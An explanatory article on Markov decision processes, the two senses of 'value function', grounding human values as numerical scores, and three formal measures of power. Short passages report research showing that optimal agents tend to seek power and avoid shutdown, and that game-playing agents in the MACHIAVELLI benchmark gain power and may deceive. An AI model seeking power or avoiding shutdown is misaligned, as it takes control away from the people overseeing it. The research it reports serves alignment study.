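# Value functions for human values in Markov decision process agents

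## Markov decision processes, human values and the two meanings of "value function"

A designer who wants an artificial agent to respect a human value, such as safety or benevolence, can write that value as a function that takes a state of the world or an action and returns a number for how far it promotes the value. An agent usually has several such functions, one per value, and a decision procedure that uses their outputs to choose an action. Researchers who build these agents often call the functions "value functions". In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, a "value function" is instead a forecast of future reward. Calling the ethical function a *per-value score function* and the forecast an *expected-return function* distinguishes them. Both belong to the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process.

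### The model

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes an agent that makes one choice after another without knowing for certain what each choice will lead to. The textbook section *Decision Processes* builds it from four parts:

- S, a set of states, each a description of how the world stands at one moment;
- A, a set of actions;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
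- R(s, a), the reward, a number for what the agent can expect to gain at once by doing a in s.

The designer also adds a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait for it.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. An agent that is meant to keep promises therefore needs a state that records the promises it has made.

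At each step the agent observes the state and acts, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A policy, written π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

*Decision Processes* works through a small example. Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax, and is either healthy or sick. Sam's estimates are these:

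| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| healthy | party | 10 | 0.70 |
| sick | relax | 0 | 0.50 |
| sick | party | 2 | 0.10 |

In both states, partying gives a higher reward than relaxing but makes sickness the following weekend more likely. With two states and two actions, there are four policies, from "always party" to "always relax".

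### Returns and the Bellman equation

Comparing policies means comparing whole streams of rewards, and for that the agent needs to turn a stream into one number, the return. Simple addition fails when the process never ends, because an endless run of 1s and an endless run of 100s both add up to infinity. Averaging has the opposite fault: a million followed by 1s forever has the same long-run average as 0 followed by 1s forever. The usual choice is the discounted return,

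r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

which can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.8, as in Sam's case, that multiple is 5. One can also read γ as the probability that the agent is still running at the next step.

The expected-return function V^π(s) is the average discounted return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. This is what reinforcement learning textbooks mean by "value function". The lecture notes MIT's *Value Functions* derive its central property by splitting the sum in two, the reward for the first action and everything after it. Everything after it is again an expected return, one step later and so discounted once:

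V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

This is the Bellman equation. For the best policy the agent takes whichever action makes the right-hand side largest:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

Textbooks write the expression in brackets as Q⋆(s, a), the expected return from doing a now and acting optimally ever after.

For Sam the equations are short enough to solve by hand. Take the policy "party when healthy, relax when sick". When Sam is sick,

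V(sick) = 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 V(healthy) + 0.5 V(sick)),

so V(sick) is two thirds of V(healthy). When Sam is healthy,

V(healthy) = 10 + 0.8 × (0.7 V(healthy) + 0.3 V(sick)) = 10 + 0.72 V(healthy),

which gives V(healthy) = 10/0.28 = 35.71 and V(sick) = 23.81. To see whether this policy is the best one, try changing a single choice. Relaxing once while healthy brings the expected return down to 35.10, and partying once while sick brings it down to 22.0. Neither change helps, so the policy is optimal.

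With more states, solving this by hand becomes impractical. A common method, value iteration, starts from a guess and applies the second equation repeatedly. If the guess is 0 for both states, the first pass gives 10 for healthy and 2 for sick, and partying looks best in both. On the second pass, relaxing while sick is worth 4.8 and partying 4.24, so relaxing becomes the better choice when sick. After a thousand passes, the values have settled at 35.71 for healthy and 23.81 for sick. The MIT notes prove that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the method converges to the same values whatever the initial guess.

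### Which human values

A Markov decision process does not specify what its reward measures. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. A designer who accepts this, or wants to test how far it holds for human values, needs a list of values. Many designers take theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

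Values, as Schwartz (2022) describes them, are beliefs bound up with feeling. They refer to desirable goals, they apply across situations, and they serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. Each person ranks them by importance, and it is the trade-off among the relevant ones that guides what the person does. The overview by Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, gives a central goal for each of ten values, which he arranges in a circle with two pairs of opposed sides:

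| Value | Central goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
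| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

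The closer two values are on the circle, the more similar their underlying motives are. Power and achievement are compatible because personal success tends to increase a person's standing and authority. Tradition and conformity are compatible because both ask people to submit to outside expectations. Values on opposite sides of the circle have conflicting motives. Power opposes benevolence and universalism because seeking dominance over others conflicts with concern for their welfare. Openness to change opposes conservation because someone who seeks novelty is likely to weaken old customs.

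Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers added survey items for values they thought the list had missed, and the added items corresponded to the existing ten values. The number of values is less settled than their circular arrangement. A later paper, *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), divides the same range into 19 values and finds support for the finer division in 15 samples from 10 countries.

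Schwartz notes that people pursue conflicting values in different acts and at different times, but never in a single act. Similarly, each action in an MDP may promote power at the expense of benevolence, or the reverse, while the trajectory as a whole serves both. The agent's designer also has to supply the grounding, which specifies what a value label means in a particular domain. Schwartz's surveys measure how important benevolence is to a person, but not how benevolent it is for a hospital robot to fetch one patient's water before another's.

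### How agents hold values: a count

*A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (Morgan and Wyner, 2025) covers 57 articles, found by searching three digital libraries and picking further papers by hand from two specialist workshops. Many of the articles use the word "value" without defining it. Among those that define it, the consensus is roughly "abstract principles that guide behaviour". The articles often mention Schwartz's theory but never mention rivals such as Moral Foundations Theory. Many use only some of Schwartz's ten values, which breaks up the theory's structure of conflicts and affinities between values. Karanik and colleagues, and Oliva-Felipe and colleagues, use all ten and adjust the weight of each value according to its relations with the others.

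Morgan and Wyner first divide the designs by whether the agent represents the value. An implicit design has no such representation. For example, Arias and colleagues built a logic program that allocates school places and is meant to promote educational equality, but no term in it stands for equality. It contains only conditions, such as whether a student has passed a grade threshold or has a disability, and its designers expect that following them will bring about equality. Four designs are implicit, by a count of the references in the review's table of representations.

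The explicit designs fall into three groups. The largest, with 36 papers, stores each value as a label or object. The agent holds a list such as {power, security, benevolence}, and the rest of the system gives the entries meaning. In a well-known scheme by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, every move from one state to another promotes each value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. Twelve papers compute the value with a function, which typically takes a possible future state or an action and returns a real number for one value, such as power. Four use numerical representations. Three papers appear in two groups each, so the table covers 53 distinct papers and leaves four of the 57 unplaced.

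The library search required the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", which favours work from logic and argumentation theory, where labels are the standard notation. It would have missed a paper that trained an agent on value scores without using either phrase, so twelve in 53 is weak evidence about how common score functions are in AI generally. Labels and functions are also less distinct than they appear from the counts, because the Atkinson and Bench-Capon scheme uses a function too, with three possible outputs instead of a whole scale.

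The functions have no settled name. Morgan and Wyner found them called "value system function", "value semantics function" and plain "value function". The wider field also uses terms loosely. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment, the aim of making AI systems act in line with human values, vary widely and are sometimes missing.

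### Score and expected return

"Value function" is the name that does real damage, because a reader trained in reinforcement learning will take it for V. For a human value v, the per-value score function R_v takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns a real number. That is the form of the reward R. If the designer puts R_v where R stood, the Bellman equation produces an expected-return function for the same value:

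V_v^π(s) = R_v(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V_v^π(s′)

"The value function for power" could mean either R_v or V_v^π. R_v gives the power in this state, or the power gained by this action. V_v^π gives the expected discounted total of power from this state onward for an agent following π.

A human value, once someone has written it as a score, corresponds to the textbook's *reward* rather than its *value*, so the everyday word "value" adds to the confusion. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, rewards are primary and values are secondary because they are predictions of reward. A human value is primary in the same sense as reward, because it is the standard that predictions are about.

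Sam's weekends show that a state can have a low R and a high V because of the states it leads to. Suppose the rewards are scores for hedonism, Schwartz's name for the pursuit of one's own pleasure. A sick weekend scores 0 or 2 and the best weekend scores 10, so sickness is bad by this measure. Yet the expected return from being sick is 23.81. All of it comes from later healthy weekends, because under the best policy a sick Sam relaxes and scores 0. If Sam could never recover, the highest possible return would be 2 × 5 = 10, from partying every weekend.

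The two functions can also rank actions differently. When Sam is sick, partying scores 2 and relaxing scores 0, but relaxing has the higher expected return, 23.81 against 22.0. If Sam took the higher-scoring action every weekend, Sam would always party. The Bellman equation gives that policy an expected return of 31.54 from the healthy state and 16.15 from the sick one, both worse than the optimum even for hedonism. Van Roy explains in *Value Functions* (2025) that maximising immediate reward ignores delayed consequences, whereas an agent that has Q⋆ can treat a problem of many steps as a problem of one. This matters for the designs in the review because, as Morgan and Wyner note, some earlier ones settled for the best action at each point. Later work scores whole sequences of actions, which can avoid this problem.

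The same confusion appears in the review's own wording. Describing a method of ethically compliant planning by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, Morgan and Wyner write of a value function that ascribes a "reward" expected for reaching a particular state. That could mean the immediate score for arriving there or the expected return from the rewards that follow. A designer who mistakes the expected return for the score, and uses it as the score, ends up rewarding the agent for a state's prospects as well as for the state itself.

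Checking whether the number changes with the discount factor usually shows which meaning an author intends. Raising Sam's γ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases V(sick) from 23.81 to 54.88, while the scores for a sick weekend stay at 0 and 2. A different policy or a faster recovery would also change V. R_v changes only when somebody revises the judgement of how far a state or action promotes the value.

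## How a function scores a state or action for one value

A per-value score function records a judgement that somebody has to make. The natural order is to name the value, decide what kind of thing the function scores, choose the observable features that the score depends on, map those features to a number, and fix the scale and its zero point. Four published designs make these choices differently, so they differ in whether an agent receives any score for staying in a good state and in how they compare a long course of action with a short one.

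### Naming the value

A program cannot use a label such as "fairness" until someone defines it in concrete terms, and different groups define it differently. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives an example from uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help, such as covering a shift or lending chairs for a party. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that members should not ask for more help than they volunteer. That rule did not suit a community of volunteers who support older people, because the older members usually ask for help without volunteering. There, fairness came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

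The grounding of a value can also change between parts of one person's life. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, ground gender equality at work in equal pay and career advancement for equal work, and gender equality at home in an even split of domestic tasks.

Sometimes an institution supplies the labels. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) describe their work with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The hospital had already adopted the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Discussions with the doctors also revealed other values, including pain control and quality of life.

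### Deciding what to score

A score can belong to a state, an action, a move from one state to another, or a whole trajectory. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, score moves. Their valuation function

δ(q, q′, v) ∈ {+, −, =}

takes the state before the move, the state after it and a value, and returns + for promoted, − for demoted or = for unchanged. The verdict feeds an argument with a fixed form: in these circumstances the agent should do this action, which will bring about a new state, achieve a goal and promote a value. Other agents can attack the argument with a set of critical questions. One of them is whether δ really returns + for that move.

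The scheme scores the move rather than the state it leads to because the effect on a value depends on where the agent started. A later paper on the same scheme, *States, goals and values*, gives the example of money. Reaching a state with $100 promotes wealth only for an agent that had less than $100 before, and is a loss for an agent that had $500.

The choice matters more once an agent adds up its scores over time. Suppose an agent's wealth goes from $0 to $100 and stays there for three more steps. A function that scores changes returns 100, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 100. A function that scores the level after each step returns 100 four times, which adds up to 400. With change scores the intermediate levels cancel, so only the difference between the first state and the last one counts. With level scores, an agent does better by getting rich early and staying rich. Either kind of score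 fits a Markov decision process. If the designer has a score r_v(s, s′) for moves and needs one for state-action pairs, averaging over the possible next states supplies it:

R_v(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) r_v(s, s′)

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, also score pairs of states, but they replace the three verdicts with a degree of preference between −1 and 1. They use these scores to judge norms, or rules of behaviour, which change the moves that can happen. To calculate a norm's alignment with a value, they average the scores of the moves along each path the norm allows, then average the results across those paths. In their example, a car can be in one of three states, Safe, Unsafe or Accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays in Safe, so the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can move from Safe to Unsafe, which they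 score −0.2, and then from Unsafe to Accident, which they score −0.4. The average over four possible paths is about −0.22, so driving slowly is the better norm for safety.

That ranking is right, but the method could easily produce a wrong one. A car that begins in Accident and stays there also averages 0, the same as a car that is always safe. Path length distorts the result too. The path from Safe through Unsafe to Accident averages −0.3 over its two moves, but if the car then stays in Accident for eight more moves, the average shrinks to −0.06. Barez and Torr also treat every path as equally likely for simplicity, although their example lists probabilities for the moves.

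Scoring actions raises a different problem, because people do the same thing for different reasons. *Simulations with Values*, by Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, describes a simulated fishing village in which trees connect Schwartz's abstract values to concrete actions. Villagers might go fishing to be close to nature (universalism), for adventure (stimulation), for money and status (power) or to continue a family trade (tradition). Becoming a captain appears in the trees for both power and universalism, but a villager who takes the job for universalism satisfies only that value. A score function R_v(s, a) gives an action the same score whatever the agent's reason, unless the state includes that reason.

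The most general of the four designs leaves the choice open. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a *value alignment function* for a value v as any function A_v that gives a real number to each entity in some set. The entities might be routes through a city or the social outcomes of a government policy. The list of these functions, one per value, is the *grounding function*. In their running example the entities are two car routes:

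| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Short trip through the congested centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Slightly slower trip by highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

The efficiency score is the negative of travel time and the sustainability score is the negative of fuel cost, so higher scores are better. The city route is more efficient and the highway is more sustainable. Which route a traveller prefers depends on how they weigh the two values.

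### From features to a number

In Osman and d'Inverno's *value taxonomy*, a general concept such as fairness branches into more specific concepts, and the branches end in properties that a computer can test. For example, fairness leads to fair treatment, then to balanced division of labour, and finally to a test on how many tasks each volunteer has received. Only the tests enter the calculation, while the concepts above them help people discuss and revise what they mean by the value. Osman and d'Inverno note that the people affected can agree on the concepts, but engineers have to write the properties. A property can concern an action as well as its outcome, so a designer who thinks lying is never acceptable can base honesty on a test for lies, regardless of their consequences.

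The test for division of labour shows how a yes-or-no property becomes a graded score. Let Δ measure how far the actual distribution of tasks is from a perfectly equal one, and let ε be the largest difference that still counts as balanced. The score is then

1 − Δ/ε if Δ is below ε, and

−(Δ − ε)/(Δ_max − ε) otherwise,

where Δ_max is the largest difference the designer considers possible. With ε = 0.2 and Δ_max = 1, a perfectly equal division scores 1. A difference of 0.1 scores 0.5, a difference of 0.2 scores 0, and a difference of 0.6 scores −0.5.

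Several properties can ground one value, in which case the designer has to combine their scores. Osman and d'Inverno multiply each property's score by its importance, add up the products and divide by the number of properties. If balanced give and take has importance 1 and scores 0.5, and division of labour has importance 0.5 and scores 0.9, the community's alignment with fairness is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score 0.75, not 1.

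Atkinson and Bench-Capon's first version has no equivalent of these properties. The designer declares a verdict for each move, and *States, goals and values* lists this among the scheme's limitations because the verdicts aren't justified by what changed. The later paper replaces the declared verdicts with rules. A rule might make δ return + for happiness whenever the agent is thirsty in the first state and not thirsty in the second. Two agents who disagree about a verdict can then look for the rule on which they differ. Any move that no rule covers is neutral.

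Rules also save work. Zurek and Mokkas (2021) point out in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* that the original scheme requires a judgement about each value for every possible move, and that there can be far more moves than states. Their model uses numerical levels of promotion instead. They leave open which kind of knowledge is easier to obtain.

Barez and Torr also use properties. For each value, they select the relevant properties and take the probability that a state satisfies them. A function f_v then converts the probabilities for the two states into a degree of preference. They do not specify f_v, so the −0.2 and −0.4 in the car example are stipulated.

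Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a map φ that takes a state and an action and returns a list of observable properties, called features. The score depends only on these features, so two state-action pairs with the same features get the same score, and anything the designer leaves out of φ cannot affect it.

Grounding values by hand can take a lot of judgement, as their two simulations show. In Roadworld, which uses part of Shanghai's road network, the states are 714 road segments and an action is the choice of the next segment. The sustainability score is the negative of the segment's fuel consumption, and the efficiency score is the negative of its travel time. Comfort is less obvious, and the researchers scored faster segments as less comfortable, though some drivers would surely find a clear highway more comfortable than a slow street full of junctions.

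In Firefighters, an agent chooses among seven actions at a fire in a high-rise building. The values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Evacuating the occupants scores high for proximity, but it may score low for professionalism if the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. With 1,200 states and seven actions, each value needs 8,400 scores. Judging moves from one state to another could require up to 1.44 million judgments per value, although many of those moves would be impossible.

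The map from features to a score can be nonlinear. Zurek and Mokkas use the example of a mobile device's battery. Their function rises slowly below 20% charge, because any charge that low is critical, and sixteen times as steeply between 20% and 45%. It flattens out again above 45%, since a device with plenty of charge gains little from more. They call this a weight function because it expresses how much the battery matters at each level of charge.

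### Sign, scale and zero

The sign of a score is easy to get wrong. In both of their papers, Osman and d'Inverno describe the give-and-take rule as not asking for more help than one offers, but their formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and their graded version rises with that ratio. If the highest possible ratio is 10, somebody who makes ten requests for every offer gets the top fairness score of 1, while somebody who offers help and never asks for any gets −1. Swapping requests and offers in the formula fixes the error.

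Barez and Torr make a similar mistake. They define a positive number as a preference for the first state of a pair, which would make the move from Safe to Unsafe positive, but their worked example makes it negative. An agent built on the stated definition would score accidents as improvements. Both mistakes are easy to spot in a paper with a three-line example, but they would be much harder to find in a table of 8,400 scores.

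Zurek and Mokkas score situations from 0 up to but not including 1, because they assume that no situation fulfils a value completely. A scale that starts at 0 cannot represent demotion, so a situation that harms a value gets the same score as one unrelated to it. A scale from −1 to 1 distinguishes the two cases.

What 0 stands for varies from design to design:

| Design | What the function scores | Output | Meaning of 0 | Treatment of a whole trajectory |
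|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Bench-Capon | A move between states | +, − or = | "=" means no change | None in the original version, which looks one move ahead |
| Barez and Torr | A pair of states | −1 to 1 | No preference between the two states | Average score per move |
| Osman and d’Inverno | Behaviour, through its properties | −1 to 1 | Exactly at the threshold of a property | Depends on the property |
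| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Any entity; in an MDP, a state-action pair | Any real number | The designer's choice | Sum of the step scores |

For a single value, the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking. Routes rank in the same order whether travel time is measured in minutes or hours. Units matter when the agent weighs one value against another, which is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each Roadworld feature by its total along the most costly path.

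### Adding up the steps

Step scores do not by themselves rank whole courses of action. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues get from one to the other by assuming *additivity*. The alignment of a trajectory τ = ((s₀, a₀), …, (sₙ, aₙ)) with a value v is the sum of the scores of its steps:

A_v(τ) = R_v(s₀, a₀) + R_v(s₁, a₁) + … + R_v(sₙ, aₙ)

Additivity holds for fuel, since the fuel for a trip is the total of the fuel for each segment. For other values it is a substantial assumption, but it greatly reduces the number of scores needed. In Firefighters, the agent plans 50 actions ahead and chooses from seven actions at each step, so there are about 1.8 × 10⁴² possible sequences, too many to score one by one. With additivity, the 8,400 step scores for each value determine the score of every trajectory.

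The assumption also makes a value's alignment a sum of step scores, which is the form that MDP methods require. The designer can therefore use R_v as a reward and apply the Bellman equation and value iteration unchanged. If an agent combines its values using fixed weights, it can apply the weights at each step rather than to the totals, because both calculations give the same result.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the resulting model a *Markov Value Decision Process*. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of any MDP, together with

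- V, a set of value labels v₁, …, v_m (here V is a set, not an expected-return function);
- **R**_V = (R_v₁, …, R_v_m), a list of reward functions, one for each label.

Mathematically, this is a multi-objective MDP, an MDP whose reward is a list of numbers. The definition also assigns each number to a named value.

Additivity fails for some values, including the volunteers' idea of fairness. Suppose a coordinator hands out two tasks, one after the other, to Ana and Ben. Fairness should score 1 if each of them gets one task and 0 if the same person gets both. If the state does not record who took the first task, no step scores can produce these totals. The two fair trajectories (Ana then Ben, and Ben then Ana) together contain each possible first step once and each possible second step once, and so do the two unfair trajectories. Both pairs must therefore have the same total score, but the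 fair pair should total 2 and the unfair pair 0. The designer can fix this by adding a tally of past tasks to the state, though some values depend on history in ways that are harder to store. Barez and Torr also warn that preferences may not be additive.

Summing scores also makes the zero point matter. If one route has two segments that score −0.6 each and another has five that score −0.3 each, the totals are −1.2 and −1.5, so the agent prefers the shorter route. Adding 0.5 to every segment's score changes the totals to −0.2 and +1.0. The agent then prefers the longer route, because each extra segment now adds to the total. Fuel use has a natural zero, which is using no fuel. A value such as comfort has none, so the designer has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether the agent takes detours. The problem disappears when no trajectory ever ends and the agent discounts its scores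 by γ per step. Adding a constant c to every step then raises every return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### A budget to seize or share

A small example shows the whole construction at work. An agent helps a group to run a shared budget. In the starting state, s₀, it can either seize the budget for good or share it for good. The designer grounds two values, power and benevolence, and decides to score states. The relevant features are who controls the money and how the other members fare. The designer maps them to these numbers:

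| State | Power score | Benevolence score |
|---|---|---|
| s₀: nothing decided yet | 0 | 0 |
| Budget seized | +1 | −0.5 |
| Budget shared | 0 | +1 |

Under additivity, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, these six numbers are enough to score trajectories that never end. Once the agent has seized the budget it collects a power score of 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent reaches that state one step after s₀, so the expected power return from s₀ is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same calculation gives the other entries:

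| Policy | Expected power return from s₀ | Expected benevolence return from s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Seize | 9 | −4.5 |
| Share | 0 | 9 |

So s₀ scores 0 for power, yet its expected power return is 9 if the agent is going to seize the budget.

The returns would be very different if the designer scored changes instead of levels. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme, seizing the budget would promote power and demote benevolence, and every later step would leave both unchanged. Counting + as 1, − as −1 and = as 0, the returns from s₀ are (1, −1) for seizing and (0, 1) for sharing. The loss to the group then counts once, instead of at every step the group goes without its money. Scoring only with +, − and = also loses the designer's judgement that seizing is only half as bad for benevolence as sharing is good. If the designer averaged the changes, as Barez and Torr do, both policies' scores would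 approach 0 on both values as the path grew longer.

The score of 0 for power in s₀ is debatable, because an agent that is free to seize a budget arguably has some power already, and does under certain formal measures of power. A designer who agrees should raise the power score of s₀ for that reason. Copying the expected return of 9 into the score instead would double the expected power return from s₀ to 18.

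## Three ways to measure the power a state gives

Designers who list "power" as a value can mean different things by it. Schwartz means status and control over people and resources. Other researchers call a state powerful if an agent in it could achieve many different goals, or if the agent's actions there strongly affect what happens next. These definitions can rank the same states in opposite orders, and applying them requires different information.

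### Power as annotators see it

The best-known power annotations belong to MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023 to find out whether agents that chase points in text adventure games also deceive, harm and dominate other characters. It has 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain how it scores power, which it defines as the ability to influence the state of the world. Each scene c has a number I_u(c) for each of four kinds of power u:

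- physical energy, in watts;
- money;
- influence on other characters' well-being;
- effects on the social status of the agent or others.

Money and social status are close to Schwartz's definition, while physical energy goes beyond it. A policy's power is the sum of all four numbers over every scene in a playthrough, averaged over k playthroughs:

Power(π) = (1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ Σᵤ I_u(cᵢₜ)

Pan and colleagues had language models label the scenes because the models' labels matched experts' labels more closely than crowdworkers' did. The annotator needs only the text of a scene and some judgement, not the game's transition probabilities. But the sum depends on the units. Measuring energy in kilowatts rather than watts would make it count a thousandth as much relative to money. Mujtaba and colleagues report scores relative to those of a player that picks actions at random, whose score they set at 100.

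They also tried to steer agents away from power and other labelled behaviour without retraining them. They trained classifiers to predict each label from a scene and a choice, with an average accuracy of 89%, and mixed the classifiers' preferences with those of an agent trained for points:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

The table gives results for ten games. The steered rows are averages over agents that each avoided one kind of behaviour.

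| Agent | Power | Points, as % of those available |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained for points | 163.7 | 29.7 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harmful actions | 106.3 | 27.7 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 96.4 | 15.6 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 87.9 | 11.9 |

Steering brought power below the random player's level, but with α = 1 the agents also played no better than the random player. The training penalty that Pan and colleagues designed removed most of the excess power, and the agents kept most of their points, but changing the penalty requires retraining the agent.

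In these games, power correlates positively with killing, physical harm and stealing, and negatively with deception and spying. An agent that avoids power may therefore deceive more. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect this is because the games are often written with lying as the milder alternative to violence.

Such annotations can miss power that an agent holds but does not use. The labels for well-being and social status record effects on characters, so an agent that could ruin somebody but never does may receive no score for that power.

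### POWER: an average over many possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each possible reward function R as a goal. V⋆_R(s), the expected return of the best policy for R, measures how well an agent in state s could do at it. Averaging over a distribution D of reward functions gives a quantity they write in capitals:

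POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[ V⋆_R(s) − R(s) ]

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the discounted total of later rewards into an average per step. POWER is thus a per-value score function for power, built from expected-return functions for other rewards.

The agent that can permanently seize or share a common budget has three states: undecided, seized and shared. Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After seizing the budget, the agent collects R(seized) at every later step, which totals γ/(1 − γ) · R(seized). The factor in front cancels γ/(1 − γ), so POWER(seized) is the average of R(seized), which is 1/2. POWER(shared) is also 1/2. An undecided agent can move to whichever of the other two states has the higher reward, so POWER(undecided)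 is the average of the larger of two uniform draws, which is 2/3.

POWER, which measures the choices still open, is therefore highest before the agent has done anything. The designer's own scores, which fit Schwartz's definition, rank the seized budget first because they measure control already taken.

The figure for the seized budget is also low because the model contains nothing for the money to buy. Suppose the agent can put a seized budget to any one of four permanent uses, each a new state with its own random reward. The largest of four uniform draws averages 4/5, so POWER(seized) rises to 0.80. The undecided state, from which the agent can still either seize the budget or share it, has a POWER of 0.81 at γ = 0.9.

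POWER depends heavily on the choice of D. If D always gives a reward of 1 to the shared state and 0 to every other state, POWER is 1 for shared and 0 for seized. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of reassigning the same rewards among the states. Suppose one state offers a copy of all of another's useful options, and perhaps more. The first state then has higher POWER than the second under at least as many reassignments as it has lower POWER. They use the same technique to prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In many environments, that includes avoiding shutdown.

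Seeking POWER is not always the best plan. In one example, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. The alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 but has a 2/3 probability of being optimal, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals.

To calculate POWER exactly, a designer needs to know every transition probability and find the best policy for each reward function in D. The calculation also assumes knowledge the agent may lack. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the best policy with the one the agent would actually come up with. In their example, an agent has five possible final states, and reaching each of two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical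 number. With uniformly distributed rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

### Empowerment: how much actions affect later states

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that involves no rewards or goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the most information, in bits, that a sender can get through it by choosing the inputs well. Here the inputs are n actions and the output is the state sₙ that follows them:

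Empₙ(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; sₙ)

I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all probability distributions for the actions. The agent need not act on the maximizing distribution, which is only used to measure the state. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment concerns what the agent could change, whether or not it does.

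When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. In the original budget example, the undecided agent can reach two states in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The seized and shared states each lead only to themselves, so their empowerment is 0. Noise reduces empowerment. If the bank carries out the opposite instruction one time in ten, the undecided agent's empowerment drops to 0.53 bits, while its POWER drops only from 0.67 to 0.63.

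With the four uses for a seized budget added, the measures compare as follows:

| State | Score in Schwartz's sense | POWER, γ = 0.9 | Empowerment, one step | Empowerment, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 0.81 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| Seized | 1 | 0.80 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Shared | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

One-step empowerment ranks the seized budget above the undecided state, because the seized budget has four states one step away and the undecided state has two. POWER ranks them the other way round. Two-step empowerment gives the same ranking as POWER, since the undecided agent can reach five states in two steps. But the designer has to choose the horizon, and no choice works everywhere. Turner and colleagues give an example of a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles as the horizon grows.

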